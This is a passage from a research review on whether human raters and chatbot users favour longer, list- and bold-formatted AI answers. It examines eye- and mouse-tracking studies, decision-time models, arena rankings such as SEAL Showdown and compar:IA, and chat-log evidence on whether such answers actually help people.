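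The researcher would also need to know whether readers had adjusted. Arena's coefficient for length barely changed between 2024 and April 2025, so voters seem to have given length about the same weight in both years. If length became a less reliable sign of quality over that period, their mistake grew, but if its reliability held steady, they may have been right not to change. Preliminary evidence from Hosking and colleagues suggests that at least one cue, assertiveness, may have become less reliable. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good.

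A test of whether lists help would measure how much readers understand from a list and from a paragraph containing the same facts. Checking correctness would be too narrow, because the facts are equally correct in both. The test would also measure whether any advantage lists have shrinks as models start to put everything in lists, including arguments that depend on words like "because" and "but".

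## Whether raters read the answers, and whether closer reading changes the choice

The explanation based on rating conditions depends on two claims: that raters don't read the answers closely, and that they would care less about length and formatting if they did. Researchers can test the first by recording where raters look or point the mouse. The second is harder to test because people who skim may differ in other ways from people who read closely, and some pairs of answers need less reading than others.

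### Where raters stop reading

De Langis and colleagues collected 3,000 choices, three for each of 1,000 pairs of answers. Their blurred display counted a word as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters read 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompts. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in the answer they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected answer and 15.6 of the chosen one. (These counts must use a looser definition of reading, since 45% of a typical answer would be about 60 words.)

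So raters often decide before they finish reading. The researchers think raters recognize a poor answer early and stop, which would be a sensible way to save time. But a rater could also lose patience and reject an answer before reaching its best part, and the data on skipped words would look the same in both cases.

Raters who read more of the text did not agree more often. Those who made the same choice had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. Raters who re-read were more likely to agree. They returned to text they had already read in 54% of comparisons, most often in the answer they ended up choosing. However, raters who read slowly or went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree. This is probably because difficult pairs make people both hesitate and disagree, in which case these figures reflect the difficulty of the pairs more than the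 raters' habits.

Agreement is also a poor test of whether raters rely on length, because two people who always pick the longer answer will always agree. The records of where raters stopped reading could provide a better test. Suppose one answer has 100 words, the other has 200, and a rater stops halfway through the longer one. The rater hasn't read the second half but can see that it exists, because blurred text still takes up space. If such raters still favored the longer answer, the information in its second half couldn't be the reason. People tend to stop reading answers they dislike, so this preference would be harder to find, and more convincing if found. De Langis and colleagues have released their data, so this test wouldn't need new raters.

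The study may not reflect ordinary rating work well. The answers averaged only 130 to 140 words, partly because the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, and an 800-word answer gives raters far more to skip. The display also changed how people read. Raters spent about 0.32 seconds per word, or just under 190 words a minute, and some people in a pilot study complained that the mouse slowed them down, which gives raters a reason to stop early. But the instructions told raters to read both answers carefully, and some pilot participants felt that the small window of clear text helped them focus. Skipping could therefore be more or less common on a normal screen.

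The study provides no evidence about formatting. Its texts came from the conversations Anthropic collected for its 2022 paper, and the published examples are plain prose without lists or headers.

### How much skipping is normal

Reading 55% of the words is close to what careful readers do. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory. All had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English. They read two answers one at a time, rated each, and then chose between them. They could decline up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they didn't know enough about the subject. The answers averaged only 58 words, but the readers' eyes passed over about 51% of the words without stopping.

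Skilled readers don't need to look directly at every short or predictable word, so a rater whose mouse stops on 55% of the words may have read the whole answer. The increase in skipping toward the end is much better evidence that raters stop early, since someone reading normally would skip words throughout the text.

The laboratory study's "chosen" and "rejected" labels came from earlier rankings by the volunteers who created OASST1, the collection of conversations that supplied the texts, not from the choices of the study's 24 readers. The chosen answers were clearly longer than the rejected ones, but this doesn't show that careful readers favor length. For each prompt, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues picked the two answers furthest apart in the volunteers' rankings, which exaggerates any difference between highly and poorly ranked answers, including in length. Volunteers also wrote the answers,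 so a very short one may have been short because its author made little effort.

The laboratory readers agreed with the volunteers' rankings on only 58% of pairs, with a range of 42% to 70% across the eight groups of readers. If the volunteers preferred the longer answer in 80% of pairs, and the readers' agreement with them was unrelated to length, the readers would have chosen the longer answer in about 55% of pairs (0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.42). The large difference in length is therefore compatible with only a slight preference for longer answers among the people whose eyes the researchers tracked. The same problem affects the finding that readers spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers, because many of those readers may have preferred the answer the volunteers rejected.

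### A random instruction to use bullet points

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing formatting. Its dataset, IFLLM, comes from 1,336 conversations between AI models and 59 Mechanical Turk workers. In each conversation, a worker chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it, and had to spend at least 90 seconds doing so. In 695 of the conversations, two models answered side by side and the worker picked the better answer. Software recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and estimated from the webcam where the worker was looking.

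The workers paid most attention to the beginning of an answer, much as people do when scanning web pages. They quickly reached the end of short answers and reread them, but spent more of their time near the top of long ones. Reading paths varied widely, and one group of paths came from workers who hardly read the answer.

That group remained even after the researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers, first for reading too little, according to gaze records, and then for writing weak summaries of the conversations. The removed workers had completed 9.4% of the tasks. By comparison, about 24% of votes would have to go to the longer answer regardless of its content to explain the 62% win rate for longer answers in 2023, if all other votes split evenly. This kind of screening catches only the clearest cases, though, and a worker can write a decent summary after reading only one of the two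 answers.

The researchers randomly told the AI models to answer in bullet points to learn whether an answer's structure affects where people look. However, their gaze analyses compare answers by length and position on the screen, not by whether they were written with the instruction. They used the instruction only as a possible input to a statistical model that predicted which answer a worker would prefer. It either had no effect on the model's predictions or made them worse, so they left it out.

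The workers may still have cared about bullet points. If both answers in a pair received the same instruction, it couldn't help predict the winner, and the paper doesn't specify how the researchers assigned it. Many models also write lists without being told to. But suppose each answer had an independent 50% chance of receiving the instruction, and the models wrote lists only when told to. Half of the pairs would then compare bullets with prose. If bullets won 69% of those, as answers with lists did in 2023, predicting the winner from the bullets alone would be right in 59.5% of all pairs (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.5). Models that Chang and colleagues trained on the text of the questions and answers were right only about 55% of the time. Under those assumptions, a preference as strong as the one from 2023 would probably have been noticeable.

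The same figure suggests that these workers only weakly preferred longer answers. If longer answers had won 62% of the comparisons, always predicting the longer one would have been right 62% of the time. But 695 comparisons are few for training a language model, so the model might have missed even a simple pattern.

Adding the records of gaze and mouse movement raised accuracy to 64%, and these records were much more useful than the lengths of the answers. Length may still have had an influence, because one useful measure was the furthest point a worker reached in the answer, which can be high only if the answer is long. People also spend more time on answers they like, so close reading may result from the preference rather than cause it.

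### What a quick choice means

Many rating platforms record how long a choice took but not what the rater read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea, supported by research on decisions, that people often choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, so a quick choice may not be a careless one.

A standard theory of decision-making, the drift-diffusion model, allows for both possibilities. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favors one of them by a certain amount. Let v be how strongly the evidence tends to favor the answer the rater would prefer after careful thought, and let a be how much evidence the rater needs before deciding. If the rater starts out neutral and the noise has a standard size of 1, then:

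P(rater picks the answer they prefer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 toward 1 as av increases. The table gives illustrative values, with time in arbitrary units.

| Situation | v | a | Average time | Picks the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choice | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Easier pair | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
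| Same pair, less care | 1 | 0.755 | 0.48 | 82% |

Raters decide faster when two answers are easier to compare, which makes the choice more reliable, but also when they take less care, which makes it less reliable. Both can shorten the decision by the same amount, so an analyst can't tell from the time alone which one happened.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether rating times are useful for training a reward model. They used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowd workers in which each pair has four ratings, and trained the model to treat a worker's faster choices as stronger preferences. They grouped comparisons by worker and by length so that slow readers and long texts wouldn't distort the results. The times were not a useful signal. Agreement among the four raters was much more helpful, and raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points. The researchers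 suspect the times were misleading because workers also answered several other questions about each pair. The fast choices may also have been a mixture of easy and careless ones.

The raters in de Langis and colleagues' study took less time per word when they agreed (0.315 seconds) than when they disagreed (0.338 seconds). This fits the idea that quick choices are often easy ones, but the difference is small.

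The unusually fast rater in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a student, took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories. Each story had roughly 500 words, so reading both in full would require more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent on the six ratings. The researchers kept this student's ratings partly because excluding them changed the results by at most 1.9 percentage points, while excluding some slower raters changed the results by up to 4.1. This check is weak because two raters agreed on which story was better overall only 52% of the time. With agreement so close to chance, removing a careless rater may change the results about as much as removing a careful one.

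The same study has some evidence on fatigue. The students kept a steady pace throughout, and four of the seven said they had not felt tired. Of the three who had, one thought tiredness would have changed their ratings and two said "maybe". But a steady pace doesn't rule out worse judgment, and people may not notice when their own judgment gets worse.

It also provides an example of readers who mostly took their time and did not favor length. In all 20 comparisons between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, R1's story was longer, by an average of 95 words. R1's stories won 43% of the votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 58%. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of length, and readers may want different things from a story than from an answer.

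### How often raters repeat their own choices

Researchers can also find unreliable choices by asking people to choose again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people made the same choice again in 68% of comparisons overall. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called one answer "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

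Suppose a rater has a usual preference in each pair and picks that answer with probability p each time, independently of what they chose before. The chance of making the same choice twice is:

P(same choice) = p² + (1 − p)²

A repeat rate of 68% gives p = 0.80, so about one vote in five would go against the rater's own usual preference. For strong preferences, p would be about 0.85, and for slight ones, about 0.71. These values are approximate because raters could also call the two answers about the same.

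This inconsistency helps explain why different raters disagree so often. Even if everyone had the same usual preferences and followed them 80% of the time, two raters would agree on only 68% of pairs. Agreement in de Langis and colleagues' data corresponds to about 63%, not much lower. If their raters were about as inconsistent as these ten people, much of the disagreement would come from raters who might have chosen differently on another day, and a smaller part from lasting differences in taste.

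Inconsistent choices, like random votes, can't alone create a preference for length or lists, but they make it easier for a weak cue to decide the outcome. If people use length and headings mainly to settle close calls, these features should matter most when people only slightly prefer one answer.

But the same study found that headings also mattered when people had a clear preference. Among 291 such comparisons, the difference in the number of headings was the strongest of 12 predictors of which answer people chose, and relative length was second. With everything else equal, an answer one standard deviation ahead in headings would win about 66% of the time, and one equally far ahead in length would win about 64%. These results make it unlikely that headings are only a tiebreaker. However, the researchers didn't publish the same analysis for slight preferences, so it isn't clear whether headings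 matter even more there. They also didn't vary headings or length on purpose, so answers with more headings may have won because they covered more of what people wanted.

### The missing experiment on time pressure

No experiment appears to have given raters different amounts of time and measured how much weight they then put on length or formatting. The studies of reading also don't check whether these preferences grow during a rating session. The claim that hurry or fatigue creates the preference depends on these comparisons. Raters do stop reading early, but nobody has shown that this is why they choose longer or formatted answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' careful raters still strongly preferred lists, but there was no hurried group to compare them with.

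The drift-diffusion model shows why the result isn't obvious in advance. Consider two answers with equally good content. Suppose the rater notices which one is longer before reading and starts with a small lean toward it, b, which is less than a. If nothing the rater reads afterward favors either answer, then:

P(rater picks the longer answer) = 1/2 + b / (2a)

With b = 0.2 and a = 1, the longer answer wins 60% of the time. If time pressure cuts a to 0.5, the longer answer wins 70% of the time, because the rater has less chance to overcome the first impression. The explanation based on rating conditions depends on this effect.

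But the rater might keep finding reasons to prefer the longer answer while reading. Length would then contribute to v, and a v of about 0.2 would also give a win rate of 60% when a = 1. Under the same time pressure, the win rate would fall to about 55%, because the rater would find fewer reasons before stopping. An experiment that varies time pressure could therefore help distinguish a quick first impression from a preference that grows with reading.

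To run it, a researcher would randomly assign each rater a limit of one minute per pair, three minutes per pair, or no limit. Each pair would contain two versions of the same answer, differing only in length in one set and only in the use of lists in another. Showing the pairs in random order would let the researcher check for fatigue by comparing choices on the first and last pairs of a session. Each rater should keep the same time limit throughout, because Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked under a timer behaved much the same way after it was removed.

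The cost would be modest. If lists won 69% of comparisons among hurried raters and 60% among the others, about 440 independent votes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher, because several votes from the same person or on the same pair carry less information. But de Langis and colleagues paid participants only $900 for 3,000 choices. Even with longer sessions and higher pay, the study would cost very little compared with what AI companies spend on ratings.

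Existing data could provide an easier first check. MultiPref records who made each choice and how long it took, so an analyst could see whether the same worker favors longer answers or lists more when choosing quickly than when choosing slowly. The result would only be suggestive, because workers may also choose quickly when the longer answer really is much better.

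## Whether users asking their own questions show the same preference

Until someone runs that experiment, we can check indirectly by looking at people who compare answers to their own questions. They usually want the answer, compare only a few pairs, and aren't timed. If long paid sessions cause the preference for longer and formatted answers, that preference should be weaker among these users.

### Comparisons inside ordinary chats

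SEAL Showdown, a ranking that Scale AI launched in September 2025, comes closest to testing this. It draws on a chat app where people can use models from several companies. The app occasionally offers a comparison, which users can skip before seeing either answer. Those who accept see one answer from the model they were already using and one from a rival model, with the names hidden, and choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning answer, so the choice affects users in a way that it doesn't affect paid raters.

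According to Scale AI, about 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, and those who made fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of all comparisons. Most prompts were everyday questions, chat or requests to write something, and only 12.4% involved coding.

Users asking their own questions still favored longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If it makes no difference which side of the screen an answer is on, the longer answer lost 20% of these comparisons and tied 13%, so it won 77% of those that had a winner. Its win rate kept rising as the gap in length grew, whereas the preference for longer answers had weakened at large gaps among the Indian raters and reversed among the Chinese raters.

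Long rating sessions can't be the only cause of a preference this large. Users with 20 or more comparisons cast 4.7% of the votes. If they cast that same share at every length gap and always chose the longer answer, while everyone else split evenly, the longer answer would win only about 52% of the time (0.047 + 0.953 × 0.5).

As on Arena, however, nobody assigned the lengths at random, and answers that differ by 1,500 words usually differ in content too. Scale AI also fitted a formula like Arena's and found that length, richer formatting and longer loading time were all still associated with winning. It reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell how much of the 77% would remain.

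### How each adjustment moved the rankings

The table shows how five of the 13 models ranked before and after each adjustment. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so several can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
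| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell the most when Scale AI adjusted for length. After Scale AI added more models in November, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without the adjustments and 12th with all the adjustments applied, according to *SEAL Showdown: Insights from GPT-5*.

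OpenAI's o3 gained the most from the Markdown adjustment because it often answered in plain text. The smaller o4-mini often did too, and its score also rose, though its rank didn't change. Both models probably used plain text by default. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a post on the company's developer forum, *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting*, its reasoning models avoid Markdown when used through the API unless the developer asks for it. Scale AI showed their output unchanged, next to other models' answers with rendered headers and bold text.

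This is useful evidence because a default setting has little to do with how well a model reasons. But the adjusted rank is an estimate of how o3 would have done with formatting. Scale AI could have measured this by asking o3 for Markdown in a random half of its comparisons.

Scale AI suggests that users prefer slower answers because they take the wait as a sign of careful work. The compar:IA study of waiting times found no such benefit, and its evidence is stronger because the delays were unrelated to the answers. In Showdown, by contrast, a slow answer often came from a model that had spent longer reasoning. Claude models with extended thinking beat the versions without it on harder prompts, so on those prompts users may have preferred slower answers because they were better.

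### Users who are also raters

Showdown's users may be less typical of chatbot users because of their paid work. Gu (2025) explains in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that the chat app is a perk for contributors to Outlier, Scale AI's platform for paid AI training work. Gu told Bloomberg that taking part in Showdown is "voluntary and unpaid" (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). But a user who has made few comparisons in Showdown may still have spent months comparing answers for money. They may bring the same habits to their own chats, or use the app when tired after a shift.

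The users were also young, with a median age of 31, and 88.6% were graduates or current students. Scale AI sells human ratings to AI developers, so it benefits if customers see its contributors as typical users. It doesn't let outsiders see the votes behind the rankings, so they can't check whether answer length affected the results.

Even a rested user with no rating experience has a reason to skim in Showdown, because they wanted one answer and now have two to read, which may run to thousands of words. The results therefore don't show whether users skimmed, took length as a sign of quality, or got more out of the longer answers.

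Scale AI made one direct comparison between users' judgments in their own chats and those of people asked to test models. GPT-5, a reasoning model separate from GPT-5 Chat, ranked surprisingly low among users in their own chats. The company then commissioned people to write prompts to test it against 12 other models, and GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons with 11 of them. So the two groups judged GPT-5 in much the same way. But the comparison didn't measure length or formatting, so it can't show whether both groups gave them the same weight.

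### Votes from the French public

compar:IA avoids several of these problems. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that the site offers no pay, badges or rankings of users, and doesn't require an account. By February 2026 it had more than 300,000 unique visitors and about 250,000 votes, or less than one vote per visitor. The government publishes the data, although without user identifiers, so nobody can check how many votes came from a few enthusiasts.

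Some people visit the site for reasons other than getting an answer. Many schools use it, and some people come to test the models. Termignon and colleagues also think that visitors avoid confidential or work-related questions because the site may publish them. They acknowledge that some voters may not read both answers and may vote based on length or formatting.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 French votes that had a winner, using a formula similar to Arena's. The table converts the results into the chance that an answer wins an otherwise even contest if it has one standard deviation more of a given feature.

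| Feature | Adjusted for other formatting | Also adjusted for length and language |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 54.3% | 52.6% |
| Headers | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Lists | 51.6% | 50.4% |
| Length | – | 52.0% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | 53.9% |

Formatting also predicts votes among unpaid members of the public. Of the three formatting features, bold text has the strongest link to votes, although on Arena it had the weakest. The figure for lists in the last column is too small to distinguish from zero. The figure for length is probably too low, because the formula also includes the ratio of different words to total words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, so it accounts for part of the effect of length.

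Extra length mattered much more when answers were short. Among answers below the median length, one standard deviation of extra length gave a 59% chance of winning, compared with 52% among longer answers. We would expect this if people want enough information and don't care about length beyond that. But it would also happen if voters simply favored whichever answer looked longer, since 200 extra words are easier to notice next to a 100-word answer than a 1,000-word one.

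The result for vocabulary is some evidence that voters read at least part of the text, because varied wording, unlike bold type, can't be seen at a glance. The measure is calculated over 50 words at a time, so it barely depends on length. Voters may have preferred specific information rather than the varied wording itself, since answers with more of that information also tend to use more varied vocabulary.

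Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it gave a response a 53.7% chance of winning when people voted after one message and 50.8% when they voted after several. The figures for length were 52.6% and 51.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller effect of bold text is the opposite of what we would expect if people relied on formatting more as they tired. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that the effect shrinks because voters in longer conversations have seen how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. They also caution that users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

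### Differences between tasks

The preference for formatting should vary by task if formatting helps readers, but stay about the same across tasks if people use it as a shortcut for judging every answer. The French votes contain some evidence for both explanations.

Code blocks, which set code apart from the surrounding text, raised the chance of winning to 53.1% for coding requests but lowered it to 48.4% for writing requests. This makes sense if voters care about usefulness, because code blocks make code easier to copy but have no obvious purpose in a letter. Bold text did best for advice (58.1%) and summaries (57.4%), where it can point readers to the main conclusion. It showed no clear benefit for translations.

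Lists fit this account less well. Their only statistically clear benefit was for explanations, at 53.4%. Explanations often depend on how one point leads to the next, and lists are most likely to do harm in such cases. But many explanations consist of separate points, and this group had by far the most votes, which made a small effect easier to detect. These differences are only suggestive, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks by keywords without checking the method's accuracy, and about a third of the prompts fit no category.

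The subject mattered less. Bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subjects the researchers tested, from education (53.5%) to politics and government (62.1%).

On compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, adjusting for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with seven sets of capability tests, adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven. For a broad index covering 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. If formatting only misled voters, the adjustment should have brought the rankings closer to the test results.

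All of these changes were within the margin of error, so they don't show that the adjustment made the rankings worse. They do count against the idea that formatting only adds noise that hides a model's real ability. But capability tests don't measure how easy an answer is to use, so they are weak evidence of whether formatting helped the people who voted for it.

### Differences between groups of users

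Self-selected visitors may also have unusual tastes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study that addressed this by recruiting 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific and balancing them by age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that balanced samples matter.

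Participants chose their own topic, sent each message to two anonymous models at once, and had to exchange at least three messages before judging the models. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. Participants were somewhere between paid raters and end users, since they picked the question but might never have asked it without being paid. Some took part more than once, but each task involved only one pair of models, so fatigue probably had little effect.

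People's preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over.

HUMAINE had people compare two models on task performance and, separately, on communication style and presentation, but it didn't measure length or formatting. People aged 18 to 34 rated the models equal on task performance in 32% of comparisons but declared an overall tie in only 9.7%. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner although they had rated the models equal on task performance. For people 55 and over, the figures were 39% and 12.5%, so the minimum was 26%.

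Something other than task performance must have decided those votes, and presentation is a likely candidate. Every age group rated the models equal on style and presentation in only 17% to 20% of comparisons, so differences in presentation were much easier to see than differences in task performance. This category covers tone, personality and level of detail as well as layout, so a friendlier manner could have decided the votes just as easily as the use of lists.

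Older people may also like longer answers more than younger people do. Petrova and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older users, and Gu reported that in Showdown, Gemini models rose to tie for first place among users over 50. Gemini models wrote the longest answers in Showdown, but they differ from their rivals in many other ways.

In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (2026), Gu, Jeong and colleagues analyzed 108,176 Showdown comparisons and found that preferences for models also differed by profession, even after accounting for style and topic. Software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more highly for coding than other users did. A single ranking can therefore hide differences in what people need, though the study doesn't show whether any profession cares more about length.

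### Ordinary use without a comparison

All of these studies show people two answers side by side, which rarely happens in everyday use. Chat logs avoid this problem because they come from users who get a single answer and may accept it, ask for changes or leave.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used an AI model to infer the preferences of 5,000 people from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The model judged that 49.9% preferred expansive answers, 36.0% preferred concise ones, and the rest showed no clear preference. It also judged that 77.1% preferred structured answers and 9.1% preferred free-form ones.

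We can learn little about bullet points from the second result, because the model had to choose between answers with "a clear and logical flow" and ones in a casual, conversational style, and a well-organized paragraph also has a clear and logical flow. The result for length is more informative. If it is roughly right, more than a third of users prefer shorter answers, which an average win rate can hide. But a model inferred these preferences, and it may have confused what people asked for with how they like to be answered. For example, someone who requests a 2,000-word essay may still want short replies to everything else.

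Follow-up messages are a more direct sign of what users want. Jin and colleagues found that 26.5% of WildChat users' messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. But comparing how many users asked for a shorter answer with how many asked for more detail would understate how often answers are too long, because a person who gets too much can skip the rest without typing anything, while a person who gets too little has to ask again.

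People also find it hard to explain what is wrong with an answer. A participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used feedback from chat logs to try to improve a model. The content of the feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

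Users who complain about formatting may not get what they ask for. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten recent models would change their usual formatting on request, for example by leaving out bullet points. The test was deliberately difficult, and even the best model made the requested change on every attempt in only about 80% of cases. Some users may therefore stop asking, so people could be unhappy with lists even if few complain.

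Users can also express a preference through settings. In December 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose more or fewer headers and lists, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. They can also pick an "efficient" style with shorter answers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. These options suggest that OpenAI expected tastes to differ, but they don't show how many people want fewer lists. The share of users who choose "less" would be useful evidence, because those users have experienced the default in their own conversations. It would probably still understate the demand, since many people never change their settings.

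## Whether preferred answers leave people better informed or more successful

Users who turn lists off may be no better at judging what helps than users who vote for answers with lists. Only measuring outcomes can show whether people prefer an answer because it helps or because they all use the same shortcut to judge it. Chat logs provide a rough measure, because a user's next message sometimes shows whether the last answer worked.

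### What users do after a long answer

In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues studied how students in an undergraduate AI course used a GPT-4o mini tutor for help with programming assignments. The researchers had another AI model label 16,851 exchanges, and two people who checked 150 of them mostly agreed with its labels of confusion and understanding. In 1,718 cases, a student repeated a question or an error, received an answer, and then wrote again.

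In 26% of these cases, the student's next message showed the same confusion. In 12%, it showed what the researchers call observed understanding, meaning the student wrote something like "got it", applied the idea correctly, or moved to a new topic without further signs of confusion.

Each extra 100 words in the tutor's answer went with 20% lower odds of observed understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Starting from the average rates, that is a drop from 11.7% to about 9.6% in the chance of observed understanding and a rise from 25.8% to about 27.7% in the chance of renewed confusion. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of answers in the shortest quarter and 6.1% of those in the longest quarter.

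The odds of observed understanding were about twice as high for answers with an analogy, comparison or example as for other answers of the same length. By these estimates, including one of these would make up for about 330 extra words. But only 90 answers did so, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5.

Nobody assigned the answer lengths, so harder questions could produce the same pattern if they tend to get longer answers. Suppose students show understanding after 20% of answers to easy questions and 5% of answers to hard ones, whatever the length. If three quarters of the short answers go to easy questions and three quarters of the long ones to hard questions, students will show understanding after about 16% of short answers and 9% of long ones. Longer answers would appear to cut the rate of understanding by almost half, even though length had no effect. Sharmin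 and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They accounted for some students appearing many times in the data, but not for the difficulty of their questions.

Their measure of understanding could also mislead. It counts a student who gives up and changes the subject as having understood, but may not count one who asks an interested follow-up question. If long answers give students more to ask about, those answers will score worse on this measure even when they help. The answers also averaged 442 words, so the study provides little evidence about whether 100 words are better than 50.

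In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) found a different pattern in about 43,100 finance conversations and 41,500 health conversations that ChatGPT and Gemini users had agreed to share. They looked for two signs of difficulty: users repeating or rephrasing an earlier request, and users asking for clarification because the AI's answer was confusing.

They also adjusted for the user's goal, which made a large difference. When people were trying to learn about a financial subject, their odds of asking for clarification were about 2.6 times as high as in otherwise similar conversations. When they only wanted to look something up, the odds were about 25% lower. This supports the suspicion that task difficulty explains part of the tutoring result.

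After these adjustments, longer answers in finance were associated with fewer repeated requests. The odds of a repeated request fell by about 0.3% per additional word, or roughly a quarter per 100 words. Length alone was not clearly associated with requests for clarification. Longer answers were associated with less confusion when relatively few of their words were nouns, verbs and adjectives, and with more confusion when many were.

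The results for formatting are also mixed. One more list item, header, bold passage or similar element per 30 words was associated with 10% higher odds of a repeated request in finance and 12% higher odds in health. In health, it was also associated with 22% lower odds of a request for clarification. Formatting might make an answer clearer without making it the answer the user wanted, but formatting was not randomly assigned either, so it may not have caused these differences.

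Repeated requests, like other follow-up messages, are better evidence of missing information than of surplus words. The method may also be biased toward long answers. Wang and colleagues averaged answer length up to the first repeated request, or over the whole conversation if there was none. If answers tend to get longer as a conversation goes on, conversations without a repeat would have longer answers on average for that reason alone. Neither study is a reliable basis for predicting what would happen if a developer shortened every answer by 100 words.

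### Whether people catch a wrong answer

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people noticed mistakes. The researchers paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to questions from a critical thinking test. The answers were 42 to 150 words long. Eight were right. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning that led to it. The table shows the estimated share of correct judgments.

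| | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| AI was right | 72% | 81% | 80% |

These figures suggest that people catch errors best in medium-length answers, but the evidence is weak. Each question came with only one answer, so the groups differ in their questions as well as in length. With only seven wrong answers across three groups, one easily spotted error could account for much of the medium group's lead. The margins of error for medium and long answers also overlap. The more convincing result is that well-paid people with no apparent reason to rush accepted many conclusions that contradicted the reasoning just above them.

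When Steyvers and colleagues did vary the length of an explanation, people became more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That can still improve people's decisions if the AI is usually right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the AI system Theta, explanations without sources raised people's accuracy by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. If p is the share of questions on which the AI is right, the overall effect in percentage points is:

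change in accuracy = 11.0 × p − 4.6 × (1 − p)

Explanations would raise people's accuracy whenever the AI system is right more than about 30% of the time. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the gain would be about 8 points, mainly because people would follow its advice more often. This is a benefit of fuller answers, even though it doesn't require better judgment. However, the 30% threshold is unusually low because people already accepted most of Theta's wrong answers without an explanation, so explanations could do little further harm.

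### Highlighting the same text

*HoT* (2025) reports a randomized experiment on highlighting in AI answers. In its method, an AI model restates the question, highlights the key facts, and highlights them again where it uses them in its reasoning. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, from a pool in which half the answers were wrong. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only answers with the highlights removed.

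| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Students who accepted a right answer | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Students who rejected a wrong answer | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights saved students about a quarter of their time but made them more likely to believe both right and wrong answers. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. If the published spreads are standard deviations across students, and the two groups were about the same size, chance is unlikely to explain the extra errors but could easily explain the gain on right answers.

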